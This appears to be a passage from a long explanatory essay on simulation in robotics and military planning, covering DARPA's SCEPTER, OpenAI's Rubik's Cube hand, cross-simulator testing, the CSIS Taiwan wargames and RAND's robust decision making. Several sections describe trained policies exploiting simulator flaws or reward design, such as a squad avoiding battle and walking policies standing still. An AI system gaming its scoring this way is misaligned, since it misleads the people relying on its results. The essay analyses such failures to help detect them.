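A victory 100 decisions away is worth about 3.5, so near the enemy the approach rewards alone would not make the squad pass up an easy win. The risk of defeat might make it do so, because losing all ten soldiers subtracts 10 points. If two equal squads fight with even chances, the expected reward is slightly below zero. From 500 decisions away, a victory is worth only about 0.06, and the approach rewards matter more.

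Corbett blames a local optimum, meaning a policy that small changes cannot improve even though a very different policy would score higher. This fits with this reading of the rewards, since steady rewards for approaching could create such a policy. The published averages cannot settle the question, but a replay of the squad's movements probably could.

If the rewards are at fault, as with Karl Sims's falling towers, a better simulator would not help, because a real squad following the same policy would also avoid the fight. With the tanks, the goal was reasonable, but the simulator let them reach it by crossing ground that real tanks could not. Someone inspecting a policy can tell the two faults apart by asking whether a real force could do the same thing and, if so, whether its commander would want it to.

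Better rewards would not fix the errors in AGAMOTTO's simulator, RIDE. Simulated soldiers cannot enter buildings or take cover in them, which is a serious omission in a village. They move in fixed formations and cannot call for artillery. Corbett wanted to train the policy partly on the leader's own plan but had not yet tested this. The method might also discourage exploits, because a human plan is unlikely to depend on a bug that its author has never seen.

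### SCEPTER's coarse search and detailed check

A search can produce far more plans than officers have time to inspect. SCEPTER, the Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency, is an attempt by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to have software narrow them down first. The software searches for plans in simplified models that run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than real time. At the lower speed, an eight-hour battle takes about three seconds. According to the programme's page, DARPA's *SCEPTER*, a few of the best plans then go to "high fidelity trusted simulators" and to human reviewers.

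The contractors simplify war in different ways. In Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI*, a scientist at Parallax Advanced Research describes flowcharts of events and possible responses, including one with almost a thousand events. Charles River Analytics combines machine learning with experts' rules of thumb. BAE Systems runs an existing military simulator many times and uses the results to build a simpler imitation of it. Experts judge which details the imitation can leave out.

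This design addresses the selection of overrated plans, because a better simulator can expose some of them. But the detailed simulators test only the few plans that won in the coarse model. If the coarse model ignores rivers, all the winners may be plans that drive through rivers, and the check will reject them without finding the good plan that ranked fortieth. DARPA's newer *DISCORD* programme, which invited proposals in May 2026, aims for a range of very different strategies instead of one best strategy. That would help if the strategies relied on different assumptions, but they would all fail if each involved driving through the same river.

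Research on self-driving cars suggests another way to choose which cases to run in a detailed simulator. *SimFusion* (2026) describes a testing program that learns where a fast driving simulator and a detailed one agree. It uses the fast one where it predicts agreement and the detailed one elsewhere. This method found substantially more driving failures than either simulator alone. A planning system could use the same method to look for good plans that its coarse model scores too low.

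SCEPTER has had time to produce results. BAE Systems won its first SCEPTER contract in September 2022, and the programme was planned to last three years, as Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *BAE Systems to develop computer-aided battle planning to find opportunities and weaknesses*. Charles River Analytics' page *MERLINS-STAFF* describes the first phase as a success for the company's approach of using strategy games to help planners. However, no figures appear to be public that compare how SCEPTER's plans scored in the coarse models and in the detailed ones. That comparison would show how much the search exploits the coarse models.

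### When another simulator catches an exploit

A plan's scores in the two simulators can be written as

$$S_{\text{coarse}} = V + C + A, \qquad S_{\text{detailed}} = V + C + B$$

V is the plan's true value. C is the error that both simulators make about this plan, and A and B are the errors that each makes alone. The difference between the scores is

$$S_{\text{coarse}} - S_{\text{detailed}} = A - B$$

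If the coarse model lets tanks cross the wadi and the detailed simulator stops them, the difference in scores will reveal the exploit. If neither simulator includes fuel, both will overrate a long advance, and their agreement will look like evidence that the advance would work.

Roboticists can measure how often policies still work when the physics engine changes. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, trained policies on simple tasks in one engine and tested them in others. They used the same algorithm to train 100 policies in each of three implementations of a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart. The highest possible score was 200.

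| Trained in | Score in Bullet | Score in OpenAI Gym | Score in ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet | 195 | 26 | 13 |
| OpenAI Gym | 18 | 193 | 76 |
| ODE | 23 | 118 | 195 |

Nearly all the policies trained in Bullet would have failed a test in either of the other two simulators, while many trained in ODE would have passed in OpenAI Gym. Policies can also transfer better in one direction than the other. On a similar balancing task, policies trained with one algorithm in MuJoCo scored 199 there and 112 in Bullet, while those trained in Bullet scored 182 there and 2.4 in MuJoCo.

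A policy can fail in a second simulator without having exploited an error in the first, because it may depend on harmless details of how the first simulates the task. In the Bullet version of a four-legged walking task, most of the robot's sensor readings were placeholders, so Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro expected policies trained on them to fail in MuJoCo, where all the readings were real. A military plan could also fail in a second simulator because the two simulators define an order or a unit differently.

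Some policies still work after a move to a different simulator. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) reports that a policy for picking up mugs by the handle still performed well when moved from the PhysX engine to Newton. The policy controlled the position of the robot's hand, while separate software for each engine controlled the joints. Policies for the same task can also differ in how well they transfer. In *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025), policies for taking objects from a person's hand were moved from Bullet to Isaac Gym. An earlier method's success rate fell below 20 per cent, while a newer method lost some performance but kept a higher success rate.

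None of these comparisons shows whether the second simulator agrees with reality, but *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) does. The researchers trained policies in Isaac Gym to remove buried obstacles, then tested them in OperaSim, a simulator with more accurate soil, and on a real excavator. The full method succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in both tests, while a simple controller and a version of the method without the main domain randomization stayed below 20 per cent in both. The obstacles in the two tests were different, so the match is only approximate. OperaSim was a useful check because it simulated soil more accurately, which mattered for digging, but the researchers know this only because they also tested on a real excavator.

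A simulator built by imitation, like BAE's, can fail in a way its makers may not notice. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, studied a neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot will move. He trained versions of it on 200 seconds of recorded walking in which the robot never fell. When he trained walking policies inside these networks, at most 0.2 per cent of the simulated attempts ended in a fall. The same policies fell in all 80 attempts in a separate model he had built in the MuJoCo physics engine. The networks had no examples of falling, so the policies could move in ways that would topple a robot and still collect reward. The falls appeared in MuJoCo because they follow from its equations. Singh did not test a real robot.

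An imitation of a combat simulator could have the same gap if its training battles never included, for example, a supply column that failed to arrive. Comparing it with the original simulator would expose the gap if the original modelled supply, but the imitation would also copy any errors in the original. DARPA accepts this limitation in a related project. DARPA's *Improving battle planning through AI* asks for fast models that can judge many plans. In answers to questions about the project, DARPA (2025) said it would score these models against the data or simulations that generated them, so a model that faithfully copied a flawed simulator would score well.

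More accurate predictions may not produce better policies. Singh adjusted a working network with data from his MuJoCo model and saved 18 versions. All 18 predicted the robot's motion in that model more accurately than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced policies that failed to walk properly. Running a trusted walking policy inside each version was a more useful test. Its rankings had a correlation of about 0.8 with how well newly trained policies walked, though Singh cautions that the test may only measure how far each version had moved from the original. The equivalent test for a wargame would be to run a plan whose real outcome is already known.

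The simulators can also share a flawed scoring method. In another of Singh's experiments, the two most damaged networks produced policies that stood still. Because they never fell, they ranked third and fourth out of nine on the original score. Singh then introduced a score that gave almost no credit for standing still. If SCEPTER's detailed simulators used AGAMOTTO's rewards, a squad that never fought could also pass the check.

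Human reviewers can catch some mistakes that every simulator shares. An officer who knows the wadi will reject a plan to drive tanks through it, but is unlikely to notice that a simulated missile hits 10 per cent too often. DARPA also wants SCEPTER to find plans that surprise people, and reviewers may reject good surprising plans along with those that exploit simulator errors. A reviewer who shared the Royal Navy's wartime belief about where German submarines fired from could have dismissed the wargame's correct answer as an error in the game.

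## The robot hand trained on many randomized simulators

Testing a policy in a second simulator can show that it depends on quirks of the first, but only after training. Domain randomization trains the policy on many simulators. In 2016, Sadeghi and Levine trained the controller of a small drone entirely on computer-generated scenes with heavily randomized rendering, as Chen, Hu and colleagues recount in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021). In 2018, OpenAI also randomized physical settings such as friction to train a robot hand to turn a block in its fingers. The engineers spent months adjusting the ranges of these settings by hand.

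A year later, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes giving OpenAI's hand a harder object and using a program to set the randomization ranges. The hand has five fingers and 20 motor-driven joints. Ordinary puzzle software worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to rotate the top face by a quarter turn or flip the whole cube to bring another face to the top. The policy earned reward for getting closer to the requested position, gained 5 points for reaching it, and lost 20 for dropping the cube.

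### What varied between simulators

A Rubik's Cube is hard to simulate. Its 26 outer pieces hold each other in place with plastic tabs, rub against each other and give a little under pressure. Akkaya and colleagues fitted the simulated hand's joints to recordings of the real hand, but they matched the cube only roughly and relied on randomization for the rest.

| Part of the simulation | Settings that varied |
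|---|---|
| Cube | Size (4.9 to 6.6 cm), mass (36 to 158 g), friction |
| Hand | Joint damping, tendon stiffness, motor strength, friction |
| Control | Delays, slack in the motors, noise in the commands |
| Measurements | Noise in the positions of cube and fingertips |
| Camera images | Lighting, camera position, colours, glossiness, grain |

The researchers also varied simulated gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, though they knew it was about 9.8 in the laboratory. Their theory was that a network trained on enough different simulators cannot memorize a solution for each and has to learn how to adjust.

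The image settings were for a separate network, which estimated the cube's position and orientation from three cameras. Without randomization, its orientation estimates were off by 4 degrees on simulated images and by 129 degrees on real ones. With randomization, the error rose to 6.5 degrees on simulated images but fell to 7.8 degrees on real ones, which was low enough to be usable.

### How the ranges widened

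The program that set the ranges is called automatic domain randomization. Training started in a single simulator with a 5.7 cm cube. About half of the simulated attempts then served as tests. In each test, the program fixed one setting, such as cube size, at the upper or lower limit of its current range and drew all the others at random. It counted how many moves the policy completed, up to 50. After 240 tests at the same limit, it averaged the counts. If the average was at least 20 moves, it moved the limit outwards; if it was 10 or fewer, it moved the limit back in.

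Each step was small; for cube size, one step changed the limit by about 0.3 per cent, so reaching the final range took around 50 net steps in each direction. The gradual widening mattered, because when Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies on the simpler block task with ranges fixed from the start, those with wider ranges learned more slowly.

### Why memory helps

The policy never received the cube's mass, size or friction, but it had a memory, a set of internal numbers that it updated 12.5 times a second. If a push moves the cube less than expected, the cube is probably heavy or the fingers are slipping, and a policy that retains this information can choose a better next push. Training strengthens the memory because retaining such information raises the average reward. The policy can then adapt to the real hand as it would to an unfamiliar simulator.

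Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials to check whether the policy learned during a trial. The first flip took the longest, and later ones settled at about 4 seconds, some 1.6 seconds faster than the first. They counted only trials that reached 50 flips, because if trials in difficult simulators had dropped out along the way, even a policy that learned nothing would have seemed to speed up. When they erased the policy's memory mid-trial, flips slowed and then sped up again. The same happened when they suddenly changed the physics, and failures also rose. When they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined.

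They also trained a small network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were little better than chance at the start of a trial, but within a few seconds more than 80 per cent were correct. Predictions about the mass of the Rubik's Cube reached only 50 to 60 per cent accuracy, perhaps because mass matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly. Block-turning policies trained on wider ranges of randomization held more information about size.

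### Results on the real hand

For the physical tests, the hand started with a solved cube and applied a fixed scramble of 26 rotations and 17 flips, which is as hard as undoing the scramble. A trial ended when the hand dropped the cube, spent 128 seconds on one move or completed 50 moves. Each policy had ten trials.

| Policy | Average moves completed | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
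| Ranges set by hand, two weeks of training | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, several months | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The same policy, using cameras alone | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The first three rows used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angle of each face. For the best result, OpenAI announced success rates of 20 per cent on the hardest scrambles and 60 per cent on those that take 15 rotations to undo. These rates are rough, since two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 56 per cent, and one of the failed trials stopped one move short of the full scramble.

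The block task gives better evidence that the automatic ranges helped, because two of its policies had the same network and training time. The policy trained with hand-set ranges averaged 42.5 moves in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand, while the one trained with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 and 13.3. Anyone choosing by simulated score would have picked the policy that did worse on the real hand, partly because the simulated test used the hand-set ranges on which that policy had trained. The best block policy completed 32 moves on the real hand, but it had also trained for much longer, so wider ranges may not fully explain its result.

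Transfer could also worsen over time. OpenAI's 2018 block policy averaged 18.8 moves when it was new but 4.0 in 2019, presumably because the engineers had since modified the hand and its surroundings.

Akkaya and colleagues then disturbed the real hand while it worked on the cube. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy had not trained on any of these disturbances but still completed several rotations and flips under each. The researchers did not measure how much worse the policy performed.

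### Robot hands in 2025 and 2026

The Rubik's Cube policy trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience. Later projects have used simulation for more practical tasks. *SimToolReal* (2026) describes a single policy, trained in simulation, that handled 12 unfamiliar tools, including hammers, brushes and screwdrivers, in 120 real attempts without further training. The policy did better with a 36-gram hammer than with a 331-gram mallet, and had trouble with thin tools. In *Mana* (2026), a robot hand used tongs, pliers, syringes and clothespins after training only on simulated data.

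Automatic widening is still in use. One of the training setups in *AnyViewDex* (2026), for example, scales its physical settings over 50 levels of difficulty. Other projects still need people to choose the ranges. *DexSim2Real* (2026) notes that DeXtreme, a well-known system for turning objects in the hand, required extensive manual tuning, and that a later project had a language model propose the ranges. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports that simulation still has not fully solved manipulation within the hand, in contrast to walking.

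Real data can be a strong alternative. In *FINGR*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a hand on 435 successful turns that people had performed by remote control. It completed 99 per cent of 300 test turns and solved all ten scrambled cubes, in about 137 seconds each. The task was easier than OpenAI's, because the cubes were 2×2×2 and the robot could set them down on a table to change its grip. *Physical AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Maddukuri and colleagues in which adding simulated data to real demonstrations improved real-world performance by 38 per cent on average, though the gains levelled off unless the amount of real data grew too.

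### The average case and the worst case

Domain randomization looks for the policy π with the highest average score across the simulators:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[J(\pi, \xi)\right]$$

As before, J is the expected return and ξ stands for one simulator's settings, which the program draws from the distribution p. Training against the worst case replaces the average with a minimum:

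$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\xi}\; J(\pi, \xi)$$

Suppose a wheeled robot has to choose one speed for a corner. It earns points equal to its speed, but if it exceeds the limit set by the floor's grip, it slides off and earns nothing. The simulated limits are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second. A speed v in that range is safe in a fraction 1.5 − v of the simulators, so its average reward is v(1.5 − v), which is highest at v = 0.75. Training against the worst case instead gives 0.5, the fastest speed that is safe in every simulator. If the real limit is 1, a robot trained on the average reward earns 0.75 and one trained on the worst case earns 0.5. If the real limit is 0.6, the robot trained on the average slides off, while the other still earns 0.5.

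In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) used a second agent to train for the worst case. While one policy learns to walk, for example, an adversary learns to push on its feet, and the adversary's reward is the walker's with the sign reversed. The two take turns, one learning while the other stays fixed. The adversary has to keep learning because the walker could otherwise adapt to one particular pattern of pushes. Raising the adversary's maximum force makes the training more pessimistic, but setting it too high makes learning unstable or the task impossible.

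Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks and trained 50 policies for each. Policies trained with an adversary performed better when the robot's mass or the friction differed from the training values, and they usually lost little performance under normal conditions. The best two-legged walker scored 5,854 with an adversary and 5,418 without, and the best one-legged hopper scored 3,590 with and 3,614 without. All the tests ran in the MuJoCo simulator, so they do not show how the policies would perform on a real robot.

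Akkaya and colleagues also tried trained adversaries to make up for physical effects that their simulator left out. They got better transfer between simulated conditions when they used neural networks with random weights, redrawn for every attempt, to disturb the hand's movements and push the cube. They suspected that the random networks worked better because their disturbances were more varied, even though a trained adversary is a stronger opponent.

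### When randomization transfers

Chen and colleagues proved conditions under which domain randomization works without any real data. They measure a policy's loss, meaning how much worse it does in the real system than the best possible policy would:

$$L(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \xi^*) - J(\pi, \xi^*)$$

where ξ* is the real system. SPOTA estimates the same difference averaged over simulators.

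The main assumption is that the real system is one of the M simulators in the training set, though nobody knows which. Suppose some policy with memory could work out which simulator it was in and lose at most C points in any of them. The randomized policy has the highest average score, so its average loss is also at most C, and its losses over all M simulators add up to at most M × C. Since no loss can be negative, its loss on the real system is also at most M × C.

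How large C is depends on how fast a policy can identify its simulator. If the simulators are clearly different, the total loss grows very slowly with the number of steps H. In the general case, it is at most proportional to

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$$

where D limits how many steps it takes, on average, to get from any situation to any other. With four times as many steps, the bound on the total loss roughly doubles, so the bound on the loss per step halves. A policy without memory cannot achieve this in general, because it keeps making the same compromise.

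Real settings such as friction can take infinitely many values, so no draw will match reality exactly. For the bound to hold, the policy's score must change only gradually between simulators close to the real system, and a share q of the draws must be that close. The bound is then C/q plus a small term for the remaining mismatch. If one draw in 100 is close enough, the bound is about 100 × C. If none is, the theorem gives no guarantee. *Physical AI* warns that a range that includes the true value is of little use if the program almost never draws values near it.

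The share q can shrink quickly as settings are added. If each of 20 independent settings has an even chance of landing near its true value, all 20 do so in about one draw in a million. The Rubik's Cube policy transferred even though its training varied more than 20 settings, so the bound is probably far too pessimistic for many real tasks. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) also criticizes how steeply the bound grows with the number of simulators, and proposes using recorded real data to concentrate the draws on plausible values.

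The theorem also requires mistakes to be reversible, which is why D appears in the bound. The hand does not strictly meet this condition because it cannot pick up a cube it has dropped. A commander does not meet it either, because a destroyed brigade cannot be recovered. Chen and colleagues show that without the condition, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of steps. Their proofs also assume a finite number of actions. OpenAI's policy fits this assumption because it chose among 11 commands per joint, but most robot controllers choose from a continuous range, and *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) reports finding no bound that covers them.

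### Errors that every simulator shares

Varying a simulator's settings cannot add a mechanism the simulator lacks. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using the equations of a walking robot. Changing the settings has the same effect as adding a turning force at the joints, and the simulator's equations fix the form of that force. Randomizing damping, for instance, adds a force that depends on how fast a joint moves, so no damping value can reproduce the force of a spring in the joint, which depends on the joint's angle.

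Cha and colleagues tested this by adding springs to the joints of a simulated humanoid after training. The humanoid was commanded to walk at 0.8 metres per second. Policies trained with ordinary randomization averaged 0.42 without the springs. With the springs, two of the three policies collapsed and the third stood still. The researchers also trained policies against random neural networks that disturbed the joints, much as OpenAI had done, and these averaged 0.83 without the springs and 0.36 with them. On the real robot, which weighs about 100 kilograms, both kinds of policy could walk on the laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat, every policy trained with ordinary randomization fell, while every policy trained against random networks walked across it.

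Random disturbances can prepare a policy for some structural errors, but they help less when the policy can exploit the error. For example, pushing high on the simulated box that cannot tip over works at every friction value, and a random shove will not tip the box either. The average over a thousand such simulators still rewards pushing high. Randomization stops an exploit only if the exploit fails in enough of the versions. The Open Ant's sliding depended on the softness of contacts, so varying that setting might have removed the advantage of jittering. Akkaya and colleagues did vary it for the Rubik's Cube, but Cha and colleagues point out that simulators often don't allow it to change during training.

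A setting can also stay fixed by accident. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) describes a robot hand whose training program drew random values for a cube's friction and mass, then overwrote both before using them. All the reported policies therefore trained with a single friction value and a single mass, although the cube's inertia and centre of mass did vary. The researchers found the mistake and listed friction and mass as not randomized, but readers could not have detected it from a list of intended ranges.

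### Ranges that are too wide

Wider ranges are more likely to include reality, but they can also make a policy overcautious. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a policy trained on widely varying physics may choose actions that are safe across the whole range, even on a robot that could do better. This is a particular problem for fast and precise tasks. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) adds that heavy randomization can slow training and sometimes does worse than a milder version. Memory reduces the problem because a policy can identify its current conditions and stop allowing for others, but it has to act safely until it has identified them.

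The usual advice is to measure what can be measured and randomize only the remaining uncertainty. *Ego2Real* (2026) does this for a pair of robot hands, varying delays and joint offsets to cover the mismatch left after calibration. In the cornering example, measurements might narrow the simulated limits to between 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second. The speed with the highest average reward is then 0.9, and a robot on a floor with a real limit of 1 earns 0.9 points instead of 0.75. But if the measurements are wrong and the real limit is 0.85, this robot slides off the corner, while the one trained on the wider range gets round.

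## Wargames repeated under changed assumptions

Playing the same war repeatedly and changing the assumptions between games is the closest equivalent in strategy to training a robot in many simulators. The best-known public attempt comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) reports on 24 games in which China invades Taiwan in 2026. People played both sides, and the researchers trained no software on the games. Their recommendations correspond to the robot's policy because both have to work in conditions that nobody knows in advance.

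### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

Each turn covered three and a half days, and most games lasted about six turns. Written rules decided nearly all outcomes. When China fired 25 supersonic missiles at a group of ships, for example, a roll of 1 to 6 on a 20-sided die meant no hits, and a 20 destroyed the whole group. The researchers built the tables for these rolls from weapons tests, past combat and published estimates. They assumed that one interceptor stops an incoming missile 70 per cent of the time, so two stop it 91 per cent of the time (1 − 0.3²). After they also allowed for jamming, last-second defences and faulty missiles, about 7 per cent of the missiles hit.

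That figure may be far too low. In past attacks on ships that were alert and defending themselves, 34 of 124 missiles (27 per cent) hit. The researchers therefore ran some games in which a quarter of the missiles got through. They also gave other doubtful assumptions a most likely value and at least one alternative each.

| Assumption | Most likely value | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| US entry into the war | Immediate | Bombers delayed four days; all combat delayed 14 days; never |
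| US bases in Japan | Available | Unavailable |
| Taiwanese army's reaction | Immediate | Paralysed for four days |
| US JASSM-ER missile | Can hit ships at sea | Cannot |
| US strikes on mainland China | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Aircraft shelters in Japan | As planned | 400 more |

Cancian and colleagues identified 25 uncertain assumptions. If each has two possible values, there are 2²⁵ combinations, or about 33.5 million. A game took a day, so playing them all would take about 92,000 years. Changing one assumption at a time would need only 26 games, but it would miss effects that appear in combination, and they did find two conditions that mattered more together than separately. They played three base games with the most likely values and 21 with alternatives. In those 21 they usually changed several assumptions at once, so it is hard to tell how much any single assumption contributed.

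The next table gives averages. "Pessimistic" games used assumptions that favoured China, and "optimistic" ones favoured Taiwan and its partners.

| Games | Length in days | Chinese troops ashore at the end | Share of Taiwan held | US combat aircraft lost | US ships lost | Chinese ships lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 14 | 30,000 | 7% | 270 | 17 | 138 |
| Pessimistic | 21 | 43,000 | 17% | 484 | 14 | 113 |
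| Optimistic | 7 | 22,000 | 2% | 200 | 8 | 129 |
| Taiwan alone (one game) | 70 | 165,000 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 34 |

China lost two of the base games decisively, and the third ended in a stalemate that leaned against it. None of the pessimistic games ended in a clear Chinese success, and most were stalemates. (Cancian and colleagues count 19 of these games in one place and 18 in another, while their total of 24 leaves room for 17.)

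Among the weapons, the JASSM-ER made the most difference. This long-range missile was designed for targets on land, and the public evidence is unclear on whether it can hit a moving ship. The United States would have about 3,650 of them in 2026, but only about 450 of a related missile built for attacking ships. Three games changed only the assumption about whether the JASSM-ER could hit moving ships. China lost one decisively, and the other two were stalemates unfavourable to China. Weaker ship defences helped Taiwan's side, because China had far more ships within reach of missiles.

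The players' choices also had large effects. US aircraft losses in the pessimistic games ranged from 90 to 774, mainly because some teams rushed aircraft to bases near Taiwan while others held them back. In another game, the Chinese player tried to defend the Chinese coast and invade at the same time, and lost the invasion fleet in the first turn. That game alone would have made an invasion look hopeless. Cancian and colleagues warn against treating the losses as statistical projections. An average over all 24 games would mean even less, because the researchers deliberately played many pessimistic games and only two optimistic ones.

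Because China kept failing to win, the researchers designed a scenario called Ragnarok to find out what a Chinese victory over US forces would require. In it, Japan refuses to allow the use of its bases and China can neutralize US bombers. China won, and the United States lost four aircraft carriers and 43 cruisers and destroyers. The researchers considered this scenario unlikely, but played it to find the conditions under which their main conclusion fails.

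### Advice that held, and advice that could not fail

Several recommendations held up under both favourable and unfavourable assumptions. Chinese missiles caused about 90 per cent of US aircraft losses by hitting planes on the ground, which supported building shelters and spreading aircraft over more airfields. For the same reason, better US fighters and pilots made little difference. In every base game, the United States used up its purpose-built long-range anti-ship missiles within a week. The shortage was worse when the JASSM-ER could not hit ships, so the advice to buy more anti-ship missiles held whether or not it could. The United States also needed its bases in Japan and had to start fighting within days.

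Another recommendation was that Taiwan should stop spending most of its defence budget on expensive ships and aircraft. Taiwan lost its entire navy in every game, but this is weaker support than it appears, because the researchers saved time by calculating the effects of China's opening bombardment beforehand and using the same result each time. The bombardment destroyed most of Taiwan's fleet before the players made any decisions. The 24 games therefore add little to that one calculation, just as training on a thousand simulators adds little if a programming mistake gives them all the same friction. The calculation may well be right, since Taiwan's ships are old and within range of many missiles. Cancian and colleagues themselves distinguish between what a game teaches and what follows from the models behind it.

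They also kept Taiwan's will to fight fixed, reasoning that nobody can wargame an immediate surrender. They state that "the rest is futile" if Taiwan does not resist.

### The blockade games

The same researchers later changed China's strategy. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) describes 26 games in which China tries to stop ships from reaching Taiwan in 2028. Each side had four levels of escalation. China's ranged from coast guard crews boarding merchant ships to open attacks on Taiwan, US forces and possibly Japan. The researchers fixed both sides' levels in 21 games and let the players choose in the other five. Two of those five escalated until US missiles struck mainland China and Chinese missiles struck Guam and Japan.

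In the games, without fresh deliveries, Taiwan ran out of natural gas in about ten days, coal in seven weeks and oil in 20 weeks. Taiwan could defeat a blockade if China used only its coast guard, but when China used submarines and mines and the United States stayed out, 40 per cent of the ships bound for Taiwan were lost. With US help, convoys kept the island supplied in most scenarios, often with huge losses.

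Some of the earlier advice still applied. Bases in Japan remained critical, and the lack of aircraft shelters again hurt the United States when the war widened. But the advice on timing changed. During an invasion, a two-week delay lets China land many more troops before US forces attack its fleet. Against a blockade, Cancian suggests that direct US military action could wait a week or two while a coalition forms.

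The advice to Taiwan changed too. The invasion games supported a "porcupine" strategy of sea mines and ground-launched missiles, but countering a blockade takes surface ships and aircraft. In CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), a recorded discussion of the games, the military analyst Jennifer Kavanagh says that analysts have long coached Taiwan in the porcupine strategy, although a blockade calls for different capabilities. Varying the invasion games further could not have revealed this conflict, because China invaded in all of them.

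Cancian also lists advice common to the team's three Taiwan projects, after more than 70 games. It includes expecting heavy losses, giving the enemy a way out and planning for a broad range of scenarios. This advice is sensible but much less specific than a recommendation to buy a particular missile. Widening the range of assumptions can make strategic advice vague, much as it can make a robot overcautious.

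### Robust decision making

The CSIS team chose its scenarios by hand. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, had already developed a more systematic method called robust decision making. Lempert and Popper recall that it grew out of work in the early 1990s, when they were studying climate change and eastern Europe's move to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes, a computer scientist, was asking how imperfect computer models could inform decisions about future wars.

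His answer was exploratory modelling, which means running a model under many different assumptions to see how the results change. Lempert (2015) describes this as mapping assumptions onto consequences without giving any one set of assumptions priority. An analyst who trusts a model can instead enter the best estimate for each setting and read off a prediction. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes applied exploratory modelling to sustainable development, looking for near-term strategies that would do reasonably well across a vast range of futures.

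The method has four main steps.

1. Generate many futures, each a different combination of assumptions.
2. Run every candidate plan in every future.
3. Find the conditions under which a promising plan fails.
4. Revise the plan to deal with those conditions, and run it again.

Suppose a staff has three plans and four sets of assumptions, and higher scores are better. A plan's regret in one set is the number of points it loses compared with the best available plan for that set:

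$$R(a, s) = \max_{a'} V(a', s) - V(a, s)$$

Here V(a, s) is the score of plan a under assumption set s. Chen and colleagues call this measure "loss" when they apply it to a robot's policy.

| Plan | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Average | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 40 | 15 | 60 | 15 | 35 |
| B | 60 | 58 | 52 | 50 | 55 | 50 | 35 |
| C | 75 | 72 | 55 | 30 | 58 | 30 | 20 |

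A staff would choose A if it tested the plans only under the first set of assumptions, or if it averaged the scores across all four sets, as domain randomization does. It would choose B if it judged each plan by its worst score. Plan C has the smallest maximum regret, because it is never more than 20 points behind the best plan, while A trails B by 35 points in set 4 and B trails A by 35 in set 1. All three choices are reasonable, and the staff cannot determine from the scores alone how cautious it should be.

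A weakness of minimizing the largest regret is that adding a poor plan can change which of the existing plans is chosen. Suppose somebody adds a plan D that scores 10 in the first three sets and 80 in the fourth. C is now 50 points behind the best plan in set 4, while B's largest regret is still 35, so the rule switches from C to B. The scores of B and C have not changed, and D is itself a poor choice, with a largest regret of 85. A staff could therefore influence the result by deciding which poor plans to include.

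Planners using robust decision making can also revise the plans in the table. Plan A does very well in two sets and poorly in two, so the planners look for what the two bad sets have in common. Perhaps an ally closes its ports in sets 3 and 4, and A relies on those ports for supplies. The planners could add a second supply route. Suppose this lowers A's score by eight points in each of the first two sets but raises its scores in the others to 58 and 45. The revised plan averages 68, has a worst score of 45 and is never more than eight points behind the best plan. Only B has a higher worst score, at 50.

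Finding the common factor by eye is impractical with thousands of futures, so analysts use an algorithm to search for a short description that fits most of the failures and few of the successes. Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures. The algorithm finds that in 180 futures the ports close and the war lasts longer than a month, and that the plan fails in 150 of these. This description covers 75 per cent of the failures, and the plan fails in 83 per cent of the futures that fit it. Planners can understand and discuss it much more easily than a list of 200 failed runs.

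RAND has also applied the method to military planning. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) used it to study which mix of munitions to buy. One of the strategies examined performed well across a wide range of plausible futures.

### Automated reruns

Software makes it much easier to generate futures. If a program could play the CSIS game in one second, a single computer could play all 33.5 million combinations in about 13 months, and a thousand computers would need about nine hours. The program would also have to make the players' decisions, which took much of the day in the original games.

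Chretien's supply game is a small working example. Two invented powers fight over a mountainous theatre. Natoa has a sturdy supply system, while Marada attacks boldly but has more fragile supply lines. The program chooses both sides' moves and plays out the campaign. Chretien used the 1,000 campaigns to find out whether his rules produced believable behaviour, not to predict a real war.

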